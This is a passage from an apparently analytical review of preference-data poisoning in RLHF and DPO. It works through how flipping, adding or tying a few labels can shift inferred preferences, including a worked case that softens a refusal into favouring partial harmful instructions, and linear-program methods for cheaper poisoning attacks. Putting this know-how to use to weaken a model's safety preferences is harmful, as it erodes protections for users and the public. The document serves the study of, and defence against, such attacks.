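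$$\frac{\partial p_{ij}}{\partial p_{ik}} = \frac{p_{kj}(1-p_{kj})}{(p_{ik}+p_{kj}-2p_{ik}p_{kj}-1)^2}.$$

At (0.99, 0.02) the derivative is about 22, so a change of 0.001 in the first probability moves the inferred probability by about 0.022. Xu and Kankanhalli call a prediction $M$-sensitive wherever the size of this derivative exceeds $M$.

### Why the two preferences have to oppose each other

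The same derivative has a second form that makes its behaviour easier to see:

$$\frac{\partial p_{ij}}{\partial p_{ik}} = \frac{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}{p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})}.$$

The derivative is large only when $p_{ik}$ is close to 0 or 1 and $p_{ij}$ is much less extreme. A near-unanimous $p_{ik}$ makes the denominator tiny, but if $p_{ij}$ is just as close to unanimous, the numerator is equally tiny and the derivative is not large. Since the margins add, $p_{ij}$ can be much less extreme only if a second strong preference, between $k$ and $j$, cancels much of the first. For a given $p_{ik}$, the derivative peaks when the two preferences cancel exactly and $p_{ij}$ is one half. At $p_{ik}=0.99$, the peak is about 25.

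| $p_{ik}$ | $p_{kj}$ | Inferred $p_{ij}$ | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 22.4 |
| 0.9801 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 12.8 |
| 0.9999 | 0.02 | 0.995 | 48.5 |

When two strong preferences point the same way, as in the top row, the prediction inferred from them is almost insensitive to changes in them. Near-unanimity alone therefore does not make a prediction sensitive, and an attacker who picked near-unanimous comparisons at random could easily end up targeting the model's least sensitive predictions.

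In the sensitive rows, people prefer both the refusal and the half instructions to the full instructions almost every time, so the predicted preference between the refusal and the half instructions depends on the few people who disagree. Here 1% prefer the full instructions to the refusal and 2% prefer them to the half instructions, so the inferred odds favor the refusal over the half instructions by roughly the ratio of those two rates, 2 to 1. A slight change in the 1% rate changes that ratio a lot.

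In the last row, the margins of 9.21 and −3.89 are far from cancelling, and the derivative is high only because the denominator is about 0.0001. The inferred probability is already 0.995, so it can barely rise, but it would fall quickly if $p_{ik}$ fell.

### The worked example, and a misprint

Xu and Kankanhalli's example starts from the same pair of rates, 0.99 and 0.02. They imagine two models trained on the same data that learn values of $p_{ik}$ 1% above and 1% below the true rate, 0.9999 and 0.9801, because of randomness in training or different settings. The first model then predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability 0.995, while the second predicts 0.50. A difference of two percentage points on a pair in the data thus leads to a difference of almost fifty on a pair outside it.

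The paper gives the higher figure as 0.96 in the example and 0.95 in a later passage. Both are wrong, since the paper's formula gives 0.995, as do the slides Xu and Kankanhalli prepared for the conference. The formula would give 0.95 for a $p_{ik}$ of 0.999, so a dropped digit may be the cause. The correction makes the effect slightly larger.

Calling the two-point difference small is more questionable. Between 0.9801 and 0.9999, the odds rise from about 49:1 to 9,999:1, and the margin rises by 5.3. The inferred margin rises by the same amount. Measured in margins, the derivative is always 1, and the amplification appears only when margins are converted to probabilities. RLHF and DPO both act on margins, and by that measure the two models already differed greatly on the original pair.

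Whether a margin could drift that far during training depends on the loss. For a pair with 99% agreement, the average logistic loss is 0.056 when the model fits the rate exactly, 0.059 when it learns 0.9801 and 0.092 when it learns 0.9999. The downward error raises the loss by only 0.003, so it could plausibly survive training. The upward error raises it by 0.036, but only if the data contain the dissenting labels. With a single label per pair, pushing the probability of the labelled choice towards 1 always lowers the loss on that pair.

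### Beyond the Bradley-Terry formula

Xu and Kankanhalli also prove a more general theorem for any model that uses a curve $g$ to turn a difference in scores into a probability. They assume that the probability depends only on the difference, rises strictly with it, approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes, treats the two options symmetrically and changes smoothly. The inferred probability is then $g$ applied to the sum of the two score differences. Its derivative with respect to the first probability is the slope of $g$ at that sum divided by the slope of $g$ at the first difference. The curve flattens in its tails, so the slope at the first difference can be arbitrarily small. If the second preference keeps the sum in the steep middle of the curve, the derivative can exceed any chosen $M$.

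The general version of the theorem is slightly overstated. It states that a single value of $p_{kj}$ works for every $p_{ik}$ close enough to 1, but the proof uses a value of $p_{kj}$ that depends on $p_{ik}$. With a heavy-tailed curve such as the Cauchy distribution's, the derivative at any fixed $p_{kj}$ falls back towards 1 as $p_{ik}$ approaches 1. The proof also relies on a lemma that the slope of $g$ shrinks to zero in the tails, but the argument for that lemma has a gap because the five assumptions don't rule out ever narrower spikes in the slope. Neither problem affects the Bradley-Terry model, where the result follows from the explicit formula.

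### How common is high sensitivity?

Every combination of $p_{ik}$ and $p_{kj}$ is a point in a square with sides of length 1. Xu and Kankanhalli integrate over the sensitive part of the square and find that its area, for $M>1$, is

$$A(M) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{M-1}{M+1} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}\ln\frac{\sqrt{M}+1}{\sqrt{M}-1}.$$

| Derivative above | Share of the square |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% |
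| 10 | 0.32% |
| 20 | 0.08% |

For a large threshold $M$, the area is close to $1/(3M^2)$, so doubling $M$ cuts it to about a quarter. Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that the corresponding area is smaller for models of rankings over three or more options. The points with a derivative above 10 lie in two opposite corners. In one, $p_{ik}$ must be above 0.974 and $p_{kj}$ below 0.091; in the other, $p_{ik}$ must be below 0.026 and $p_{kj}$ above 0.909. Xu and Kankanhalli consider the regions non-negligible even for fairly large $M$, which is hard to reconcile with an area of about a third of one percent at $M = 10$.

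Real pairs are not spread evenly over the square, however, so the area is not a probability. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two public reward models on the 8,552 test comparisons in HH-RLHF. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave 57% of the pairs a probability below 0.10 or at least 0.90, where an even spread would put 20%, and gave 21% of the pairs a probability of 0.99 or more. A much smaller reward model from the OpenAssistant project, based on DeBERTa, put only 18% of pairs in the same outer ranges and 2% at 0.99 or more. Xu and Kankanhalli also argue that widely spread scores make strong preferences common. If scores follow a normal distribution with a variance above 1, the resulting probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 instead of around one half.

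These preferences are strongly held only in the sense that their margins are large. On 1,184 pairs, or 14%, the Nemotron model put more than 95% probability on the response the annotator had rejected. Agreement among people is much harder to place on the square. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) collected datasets with repeated labels. The best-covered human dataset averaged 7.56 labels per pair, but it is a small subset of a collection of Reddit summaries in which most comparisons have one label. Four labels per pair, as in MultiPref, cannot show an agreement rate between 75% and 100%. If a model reproduced the observed rates exactly, the highest derivative on pairs with some dissent would be 1.3 with four labels and 2.3 with eight. Anything higher comes from unanimous pairs, whose margins depend on how the model generalises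 and when training stops.

The square also doesn't show how often two comparisons share an option. In HH-RLHF each prompt comes with two responses, so the data contain no chain from $i$ through $k$ to $j$. The Bradley-Terry model also infers how much better one response is from how often people choose it, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) found that it poorly predicted the strengths that labelers reported directly. If people's preferences don't follow the formula, the inferred $p_{ij}$ may be wrong even when it is stable.

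### A reward model that preferred the worse answer

To show the effect in a real model, Xu and Kankanhalli took an HH-RLHF prompt that asks how to poison someone without killing them. The preferred response asks why the user wants to know, and the rejected one helps at length. The Nemotron model favoured the preferred response with a probability of 0.9993. When they added a sentence to that response saying the assistant wasn't sure it wanted to answer, the probability fell to 0.982. They also cut the harmful answer down to a brief hint, which the model preferred to the long version almost every time.

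The original question beat the brief, harmful hint with a probability of 0.95, but the more reluctant version beat it with a probability of only 0.44, so the model preferred the hint to the more reluctant version. This closely resembles the example of the refusal, the full instructions and the half instructions.

This case is vivid but weaker evidence than it seems. A reward model gives each response a single score, so the three probabilities have to obey the formula, and their agreement confirms nothing about training. The added sentence lowered the score by about 3.3, a large penalty for a harmless change, which looks like a fault in how the model scores reluctance. The fault was hard to see in the probabilities near 1 but became visible in the comparison with the brief hint. Xu and Kankanhalli built the case by hand and altered no training data.

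### The experiment on animal preferences

Xu and Kankanhalli did alter the training data in their main experiment. They generated questions asking which of two animals the model prefers, drawn from dog, cat and bird, and paired each question with a chosen and a rejected answer. In each dataset, 99% of the comparisons between the first and second animals favoured the first. The share favouring the second animal over the third varied across datasets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. No dataset compared the first animal with the third. They repeated the experiment for all six orderings of the animals, in case the language model already favoured one of them.

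They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with DPO for one pass, using three random seeds and a beta of 0.1. They then asked each trained model 200 times to choose between the first and third animals, and again between the second and third, and counted the answers.

The model's preference for the first animal over the third swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the training data. Some models that gave the same answers about one pair gave very different answers about the other. The pattern recurred in a second model, Zephyr-7B-alpha. When the fixed rate was 0.5 instead of 0.99, the two preferences in Llama moved roughly in proportion, as the formula predicts. This control is the best evidence that the strong preference contributed to the swing.

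Xu and Kankanhalli admit that some large shifts fell outside the predicted sensitive regions. They suggest that existing biases in the language models and difficulties in optimisation were responsible, and leave the matter to later work. It is hard to tell whether they are right, because the design varies the second rate in steps of 0.05. With the first rate at 0.99, the formula predicts that the first animal beats the third with probability 0 when the second rate is 0, 0.84 when it is 0.05 and 0.92 when it is 0.10. Most of the predicted jump therefore falls between the first two settings, where the experiment has no measurements.

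The other difficulty is that they counted generated answers instead of measuring DPO's margins. With a beta of 0.1, an answer preferred 60% of the time would make up 98% of the optimal model's answers if the reference model had no preference. That model's answers would change sharply near an even split, where the Bradley-Terry formula predicts no unusual sensitivity. One pass of training may stop well short of that optimum, but this effect could still explain some of the shifts that the formula doesn't predict.

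### From a steep slope to an attack

The theorem assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers $i$ to $k$ and $k$ to $j$ also prefers $i$ to $j$. Real preferences can form cycles, which no set of scores can represent. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cycles arise when different qualities of the responses decide different comparisons. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo also gave non-transitive verdicts as a judge, generally more often when the competing models were closer in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave even more of them.

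For the sensitive triples, the assumption that log-odds add up exactly is more doubtful than the assumption that there are no cycles, because the prediction depends on a small difference between two large margins. In those triples, $k$ either loses to both other options or beats both, so no verdict on $i$ against $j$ could complete a cycle. The analysis also assumes a finite set of options, while a language model can write endlessly many responses. This probably matters little, because the analysis uses only three options at a time.

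Xu and Kankanhalli do not model an attacker and mention one only in their ethics statement, where they warn that malicious parties could exploit the sensitivity. Their derivative describes a small change in a probability that a model has already learned. An attacker would change labels instead, and the number of labels needed to move the probability depends on the data and the training. The attacker would also have to find two strong, opposing preferences and want to change the prediction that depends on them.

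Where those conditions hold, the formula suggests how softening could work. If the attacker lowered the agreement rate for the refusal over the full instructions from 99% to 90%, the model would still strongly favour the refusal there. But its inferred preference for the refusal over the half instructions would fall from 67% to 16%, so it would now favour the half instructions. A real reward model also learns from other comparisons between refusals and partial answers, which the three-option formula leaves out, and these could preserve the preference for refusal.

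## What does one flipped or softened label do to a fitted model?

An attacker's ability to exploit the sensitivity that Xu and Kankanhalli found depends on leverage, meaning how much each altered label changes a model's scores or behaviour. Simple arithmetic gives the leverage for a single pair of responses, but the result depends heavily on whether one measures margins or behaviour.

### One pair with a hundred labels

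Suppose $n$ annotators compare the refusal with the full instructions, and a share $p$ of them prefer the refusal. The margin that fits these labels best is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. One flip lowers $p$ by $1/n$, and the slope of the log-odds is $1/(p(1-p))$, so the margin falls by approximately

$$\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

With $n = 100$, the approximation and the exact change compare as follows.

| Labels for the refusal | Margin before | Margin after | Exact fall | Approximation |
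|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 99 | infinite | 4.60 | infinite | undefined |
| 99 to 98 | 4.60 | 3.89 | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| 95 to 94 | 2.94 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 90 to 89 | 2.20 | 2.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 to 49 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

When annotators agree almost unanimously, the drop in margin from one flipped label depends almost entirely on how many labels already dissent. If one label in 100 dissents, a flip makes it two, which roughly halves the odds and lowers the margin by about 0.7. With 1,000 labels at the same 99% agreement, a flip raises the number of dissenting labels from 10 to 11 and lowers the margin by only 0.10. A high agreement rate therefore helps an attacker little unless the number of dissenting labels is also small.

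The top row shows an extreme case of the same effect, where a single false label lowers the margin from infinity to 4.60. Real training stops at a finite margin, so the actual drop depends on where it stopped.

### Large in margins, small in behaviour

The flip from 99 to 98 changes the margin about 18 times as much as the flip from 50 to 49, but the predicted probability for the pair falls by one percentage point in both cases. The refusal also stays far ahead at 98, since reversing the verdict takes 50 flips starting from 99, or 51 if all 100 annotators chose the refusal.

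A small beta sharpens the contrast between the two pairs and reverses its direction. Suppose the reference model gives both responses equally often and the language model is trained to the optimum with a beta of 0.1. On the evenly split pair, one flip cuts the first response's share from 50% to 40%. On the near-unanimous pair, one flip cuts the odds in favour of the refusal by a factor of about 1,100, but they are still around $10^{17}$ to 1, so nobody would notice the change. The attacker would need 38 flips to make this model give the instructions even 1% of the time. An attacker who only wants to change what the model does on one pair would therefore do better to choose a pair that already divides annotators.

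Softening a preference takes fewer flipped labels than reversing it because the early flips reduce the margin most. Going from 99 of 100 labels to 95 takes four flips and cuts the odds from 99 to 19. The margin falls by 1.65, with 0.70 of that coming from the first flip. Nine flips remove more than half of the original margin, and removing the rest takes another 40.

Replacing a label with a tie also weakens a preference. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatbot Arena's convention, which counts a win as two matches with the same result and a tie as one win and one loss. Under that rule, replacing one of the 99 labels for the refusal with a tie lowers the margin by 0.41, more than half as much as a flip does. When a pair's labels are unanimous, the margin is infinite, and replacing one label with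 a tie lowers it to 5.29.

### Why every flip pushes equally hard

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved an identity for a simplified version of DPO. It rules out one explanation for why a false label on a near-unanimous pair moves the margin so far, namely that the label strongly contradicts the model.

Their language model is log-linear: the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}$, where $\psi$ is a fixed list of numerical features of the text and $\theta$ holds the weights that training adjusts. Write $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ for the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the normalising constants cancel and the DPO margin is

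$$m(\theta) = \beta(\theta\cdot v - b),$$

where $b$ is a constant that comes from the reference model. Training follows the gradient of the loss. With the honest label the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and with the flipped label it is $-\log\sigma(-m)$. Their gradients are

$$g_{\text{honest}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,v, \qquad g_{\text{flipped}} = \beta\,\sigma(m)\,v.$$

Because $\sigma(m) + \sigma(-m) = 1$, subtracting one from the other leaves

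$$g_{\text{flipped}} - g_{\text{honest}} = \beta v.$$

Flipping a label changes its pull on the model by the same amount whatever the margin. If the model already gives the preferred response a probability of 0.99, the honest label pulls with a strength of only 0.01, in units of $\beta v$, and the flipped label pulls the other way with a strength of 0.99. At a probability of 0.5, the pull goes from 0.5 one way to 0.5 the other. The total change is 1 in both cases.

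This equality is specific to flips. The same formulas give the push from adding or deleting a label:

| Alteration | Push at 99% | Push at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a label that agrees with the majority | 1 | 1 |
| Add a label that disagrees | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Delete a label that agrees | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Adding a contrary label on a strongly held preference changes the fitted model nearly as much as flipping an existing label, while deleting an honest label there has almost no effect.

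The push depends on the features. In a second paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) computed its size for 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. For 35,256 of them it was zero, because the features did not distinguish the two responses. Flipping any of those labels would not change the fitted model, however strongly people preferred one response.

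### Where the strength of a preference comes in

If every flip pushes the margin equally hard, the difference between 0.70 and 0.04 must come from the remaining honest labels, which pull the margin back as it moves. The curvature of the loss measures how quickly that pull grows. For one comparison to which the model assigns probability $p$, the curvature with respect to the margin is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at an even split and 0.0099 at 99%. Over a hundred labels, the curvature totals 25 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Dividing a push of 1 by these totals gives 0.04 and 1.01, the approximation in the table above.

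For a model with many weights, the same division becomes

$$\Delta\theta \approx -H^{-1}\beta v, \qquad H = \beta^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,v_j v_j^{\top},$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons in the data. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, use this formula for ordinary Bradley-Terry scores and point out that a flip leaves $H$ unchanged, because the curvature depends on which options people compared and not on who won. That is true at the scores the model had before the flip. Once the scores start to move, so do the probabilities. On the near-unanimous pair the resistance doubles from 0.99 to 1.96 on the way from 99 labels to 98, which is why the exact fall is 0.70 and not 1.01.

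When every pair has only one label, whether a preference has "few labels" depends on the sum over $j$, which includes other pairs with similar feature differences. Comparisons about different dangerous requests may share nearly the same feature difference, roughly "refuses" minus "complies", and all of them then limit the effect of flipping any one label. A hundred such comparisons with one opposing label behave like the single pair with 100 labels. Ten thousand of them at 99% agreement provide 99 units of resistance, so one flip moves the shared margin by about 0.01.

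If no labels favor the opposite side in some direction of the weights, training can keep widening the margins, and the loss's curvature in that direction, which limits how far a changed label can move the model, shrinks towards zero. Yang and colleagues therefore have to assume that training keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the reference model when they bound the damage from an attack, because otherwise the curvature has no positive lower bound.

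### Regularization and short training

Developers usually limit how large margins can grow. A common method is a ridge penalty, which is a quadratic penalty on the distance between the model's weights and their starting values. The penalty adds a constant to the curvature, which matters most where the curvature was small.

Suppose a pair has a hundred labels and the penalty adds 10 units of resistance. At $p = 0.99$, total resistance rises from 0.99 to 10.99, so a flip moves the margin by 0.09 instead of 1.01. At $p = 0.5$, total resistance rises from 25 to 35, and the effect of a flip falls only from 0.040 to 0.029. With the penalty, a flip moves the near-unanimous pair's margin about 3 times as far as the evenly split pair's, down from about 25 times without it.

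This calculation may still overstate the attacker's influence. It holds $p$ at 0.99, which makes sense if the starting model already had a margin of 4.60. If the penalty pulls the margin towards zero, 99 labels out of 100 produce a fitted margin of only 1.59, or a probability of 0.83. The pair is then no longer saturated, and flipping one of its labels moves the margin about 1.5 times as far as flipping one on the evenly split pair.

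Yang and colleagues note that a smaller beta weakens each flip's push on the gradient, so an attacker may need more flips to cancel a given target gradient. But the push is proportional to beta and the curvature of the loss to beta squared, so with no penalty on the weights, beta cancels out of the change in the margin. The log of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities then changes by $1/\beta$ times as much as the margin. In the simple case of one pair, a penalty $\lambda$ on the weights adds $\lambda/(\beta^2\lVert v\rVert^2)$ to the margin's resistance to change, so the same penalty protects the margin more when beta is small.

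Stopping early has an effect much like a penalty. Where the loss is flat, a flipped label can move the margin a long way, but only slowly, so training may end before the model gets far. If we flip one label at the fitted margins and take 20 gradient steps of size 0.01 on the summed loss, treating the curvature as constant, the evenly split pair moves by 0.040, essentially its full distance. The near-unanimous pair moves by 0.18, less than a fifth of the 1.01 it would eventually move. That is under 5 times as far as the evenly split pair, instead of 25 times. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between attacked and clean models that depends on the number of steps in the same way. Developers often train for only a pass or two over the data, so the formula $1/(np(1-p))$ is better read as an upper range for saturated comparisons than as a forecast.

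Some direct evidence exists on penalties, though it doesn't separate strong preferences from weak ones. Yang and colleagues took 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, flipped labels chosen to steer the model towards a target, and trained log-linear models on the results with DPO. They then measured how far each model's predictions on held-out pairs were from those of a model trained on clean labels without a penalty. With 30% of labels flipped, a ridge penalty reduced that distance on all three datasets, for example from 0.110 to 0.043 on the Stanford data. With 5% flipped, it increased the distance on all three, from 0.015 to 0.030 on the Stanford data. The penalty limits how closely the model fits honest preferences as well as false ones, and for small attacks that harm was larger than the benefit. Losses that stop margins from saturating would act on the same quantity in a different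 way.

### What changes in a neural network

Language models are not log-linear, because training changes the features as well as the weights applied to them. Yang and colleagues show that an exact identity still holds for any differentiable model. A flip changes the gradient by

$$\beta\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

This expression still doesn't include the margin, but the vector now depends on the current weights, so a flipped label pushes them in different directions at different points in training.

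When the model's features are no longer fixed, an attacker can't compute each flip's effect once from them, and has to backpropagate through the network for every preference comparison. Choosing flips that cancel the gradient at a target set of weights only makes that target a stationary point, and training may settle elsewhere. A small leftover gradient at the target also no longer guarantees that the trained model ends up nearby, because that guarantee relied on the loss curving upwards everywhere.

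A similar identity, without beta, holds for reward models. Flipping a label changes the gradient by the difference between the gradients of the two scores, and this difference is constant if the reward is linear in fixed features. But RLHF then trains a language model against the corrupted scores, and the identity does not determine how much of the shift carries over to that model.

The only nonlinear test in the second paper by Yang and colleagues used a network with eight hidden units on top of frozen text features. They ranked comparisons by how strongly flipping each label would push the network, once at the start of training and again every 500 steps. At the start, the top 30% of comparisons contained 40.9% of the labels an attacker had flipped. By the last ranking, this had risen to between 41.5% and 45.8%, depending on the training method. The ranking shifted as the network learned,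 but a network this small can't show how much it would shift in a language model with billions of weights.

### A target that nobody labelled

The large change in a saturated margin has little effect on that pair, but it can matter for other pairs that depend on the same scores. In the three-option example, $i$ is the refusal, $k$ the full instructions and $j$ the half instructions. If each of the two compared pairs has 100 labels, with 99 favoring $i$ over $k$ and 2 favoring $k$ over $j$, the model again infers a 67% preference for $i$ over $j$.

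Flipping one label on $i$ against $k$ moves only one of the two margins that add up to the gap between the scores of $i$ and $j$. The linear approximation predicts that the gap falls by 1.01. The exact fall is 0.70, which takes the inferred preference for the refusal from 67% to exactly 50%. A second flip takes it to 40%. Two false labels out of 200 have then reversed a preference that no annotator expressed, while the model still expects 97% of people to prefer the refusal to the full instructions, a preference that would have taken 50 false labels to reverse.

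Direct evidence weakens the effect quickly. Suppose the data also contain ten comparisons of $i$ with $j$, split at the 67% rate that the model had inferred. They leave the fitted scores where they were but add resistance. Let $c_{ik} = 0.99$, $c_{kj} = 1.96$ and $c_{ij} = 2.21$ be the curvature that each set of labels supplies. Solving the two linear equations for the scores shows that one flip on $i$ against $k$ moves the gap between $i$ and $j$ by

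$$\frac{c_{kj}}{c_{ik}c_{kj} + c_{ij}(c_{ik}+c_{kj})} \approx 0.23.$$

An exact refit gives 0.21, and the inferred preference falls only to 62%. Ten labels on the right pair remove about three quarters of the attacker's leverage, because labels on an undecided pair constrain the fit much more than labels on a saturated one.

Those ten labels are also better targets for the attacker. Flipping one of them moves the gap by $(c_{ik}+c_{kj})$ divided by the same denominator, or 0.35. This is larger than 0.23, and it would be larger for any values of the three curvatures. In the linear approximation, a strongly held preference is never the best label to flip in this chain if the attacker can flip a direct comparison instead.

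An attacker who can inject comparisons doesn't need the strong preference either. In the original data, without the ten direct comparisons, adding one record in which the half instructions beat the refusal also brings the inferred preference to exactly 50%. The saturated pair is most useful to an attacker who can only flip existing labels and whose target comparison isn't in the data. Choosing the best combination of flips across a whole dataset is harder, because their effects can add up or cancel.

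### Leaderboards as a test on real votes

Chatbot Arena offers a larger version of the chain, with real votes and one score per language model. Huang and colleagues searched 57,477 votes on 64 models for the smallest set whose removal would change which model ranked first. Removing just two votes lifted GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. In those votes, it had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. This fits the arithmetic of deletion, where removing an upset removes a push of nearly 1, while removing an expected result has almost no effect.

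Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to flips and found that three flips could change the leader. On MT-Bench, a smaller set of 3,355 expert judgments, changing the leader took 46 flips or 92 deletions. They picked the votes with the curvature formula and then refitted the scores to confirm that the ranks changed, though a better search might need fewer votes.

It mattered a great deal which votes were deleted. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the eight other datasets they tested, random deletion never changed the leader.

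Each vote has little leverage, even in these results. With 57,477 votes and 64 models, each model takes part in about 1,800 votes on average. If $p(1-p)$ averages 0.2, those votes supply about 360 units of resistance, and a flip moves a model's score by only a few thousandths. Three flips could change the leader because the top two scores were almost equal. The ranking looks more robust under a stricter test. One flip was enough to swap the models ranked 22 and 23, but Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 12 before the new order held with non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals.

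The leaderboard also shows how other comparisons erase the advantage of flipping a saturated pair. A vote between a top model and the 43rd-ranked model adds very little curvature, but each model's score also depends on hundreds of votes against closer rivals. Those votes keep the score stable whichever vote the attacker flips.

### When one label has high leverage

A flipped label has high leverage when few other labels affect the altered margin, when regularization is weak and training runs long enough for that to matter, and when little evidence besides the altered pair determines the behavior the attacker is targeting. Near-unanimity increases that leverage only in combination with these conditions. The refusal in the running example probably fails the first and third conditions, because a safety dataset such as the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF has tens of thousands of comparisons, many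 of which train the model to treat dangerous requests in a similar way. A preference on a rare topic would be more exposed if it had only a handful of labels, all in agreement, and no similar comparisons elsewhere in the data.

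## How few flips could steer a model in theory?

Changing a model's behaviour usually takes a combination of flips. Several recent papers calculate how many false labels a chosen change would require under idealised training. The calculation is simplest for one pair of responses.

### The cost of a target agreement rate

If $n$ annotators have compared the refusal with the full instructions, lowering the share who prefer the refusal from $p$ to $q$ takes

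$$n\,(p - q)$$

flips. Each percentage point costs the same number of flips wherever the attacker starts. With 1,000 labels on the pair, the costs are as follows.

| Target agreement rate | Margin that fits it | Flips from 100% | Flips from 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 10 | – |
| 90% | 2.20 | 100 | – |
| 75% | 1.10 | 250 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 500 | 250 |
| 25% | −1.10 | 750 | 500 |
| 10% | −2.20 | 900 | 650 |

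If all 1,000 labels for a pair favor the other response over the instructions, flipping ten is enough to weaken that preference, but reversing it takes more than 500 flips. If only 75% of the labels favor the other response at the start, reversing the preference takes just over 250.

The number of flips needed also grows in proportion to $n$. In data with one label per pair, $n$ is roughly the number of comparisons whose responses differ in the same way, so comparisons on unrelated subjects don't increase the number of flips needed.

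### Different flips, same reward model

Responses usually differ in several ways at once, which can let an attacker replace one set of flips with a smaller one. Kusaka and colleagues worked out the cheapest replacement. They first assume that the reward model computes each score as a weighted sum of features of the text, and that training changes only the weights. Write $v_i$ for the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, $p_i$ for the pair's agreement rate and $w$ for the weights. At the weights that minimise the logistic loss,

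$$\sum_i p_i\,v_i = \sum_i \sigma(w\cdot v_i)\,v_i.$$

The left side adds up the feature differences, weighted by how many annotators chose each response. The right side is the same sum with the model's predicted rates in place of the actual ones. The labels affect the fitted weights only through the left side, so two datasets with the same sum produce the same reward model, even if their individual labels differ. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved a closely related result in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, a paper on how a model's choices affect people's welfare. They showed that, for linear features, the weights and the sum on the right determine each other, except for any part of the weights that affects no comparison.

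Suppose a model has two features, one for refusing and one for politeness. Annotators preferred a refusal to equally polite instructions, a polite answer to a rude one with the same content, and a polite refusal to rude instructions. Flipping the third label changes the sum exactly as much as flipping the first two together, so an attacker who had planned those two flips can make one instead.

To find the cheapest set in a large dataset, Kusaka and colleagues start from an existing attack that would change the agreement rates to $a_i$. They then look for new rates $q_i$ that solve

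$$\min_q \sum_i |q_i - p_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i q_i v_i = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad 0 \le q_i \le 1.$$

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve even with many thousands of variables. It has one equation per feature and one unknown per pair. If there are more pairs than features, many sets of rates satisfy the equations, and solving the program finds the set that needs the fewest flips. If there are at least as many features as pairs, the original attack is usually the only solution.

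The strength of a preference matters here because $q_i$ must stay between 0 and 1. An attacker can lower $q_i$ by a full unit for a pair at 100% agreement, but by only half a unit for an evenly divided pair. Each unit takes the same amount of flipping in both cases. A pair with high agreement therefore gives the attacker more room, but only for pushing against the majority. When every pair has one label, each $q_i$ starts at 0 or 1, so all pairs offer the same room and the attacker cannot use agreement to choose among them.

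Kusaka and colleagues also consider reward models whose features change during training. In the worst case for the developer, the many feature equations reduce to one, which weights each pair by its margin under the attacker's desired reward model. The most effective flips are then on the pairs with the largest margins, as long as each flip moves the sum in the direction the attacker needs. The honest model may give those same pairs small margins. Kusaka and colleagues consider this case too pessimistic, because suitable features may not exist and training might not find them.

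### Testing the cheaper attack

On synthetic data, Kusaka and colleagues could reduce the number of flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features. The reduction was greatest for an attack that flipped 10% of labels at random, probably because many random flips cancel one another, so a smaller set can have the same net effect. The program's solution often includes fractional flips, which have to be rounded to whole flips in practice. With one label per pair and enough data, this rounding changed the model's predictions by about a tenth as much as the attack did. Every pair in this test started at 100% agreement, so the test could not show whether strong preferences made better targets than weak ones.

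They then tried the method on real data, starting from an attack called RLHFPoison, which flips 5% of labels to make a language model write longer responses. They used DPO to train one model on the original labels, one on the labels after RLHFPoison, and one on the labels after a version of the attack with fewer flips. The table shows how much longer the two attacked models' responses were than those of the model trained on the original labels.

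| Dataset | Model | Flips saved | Added length, original attack | Added length, cheaper attack | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% | 91% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7B | 10.6% | 29% | 29% | 100% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13B | 8.2% | 25% | 37% | 148% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% | 49% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7B | 29.8% | 108% | 87% | 81% |
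| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13B | 20.0% | 163% | 127% | 78% |

The savings match the theory. They are larger on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, than on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907, and they shrink as the number of features rises from 3,072 in Phi-3.5-mini to 5,120 in Llama-2-13B. On a third dataset, with 3,820 comparisons, the method saved nothing. Kusaka and colleagues set aside a fifth of that dataset for testing, which left about 3,056 comparisons for training, fewer than the 3,072 features of the smallest model.

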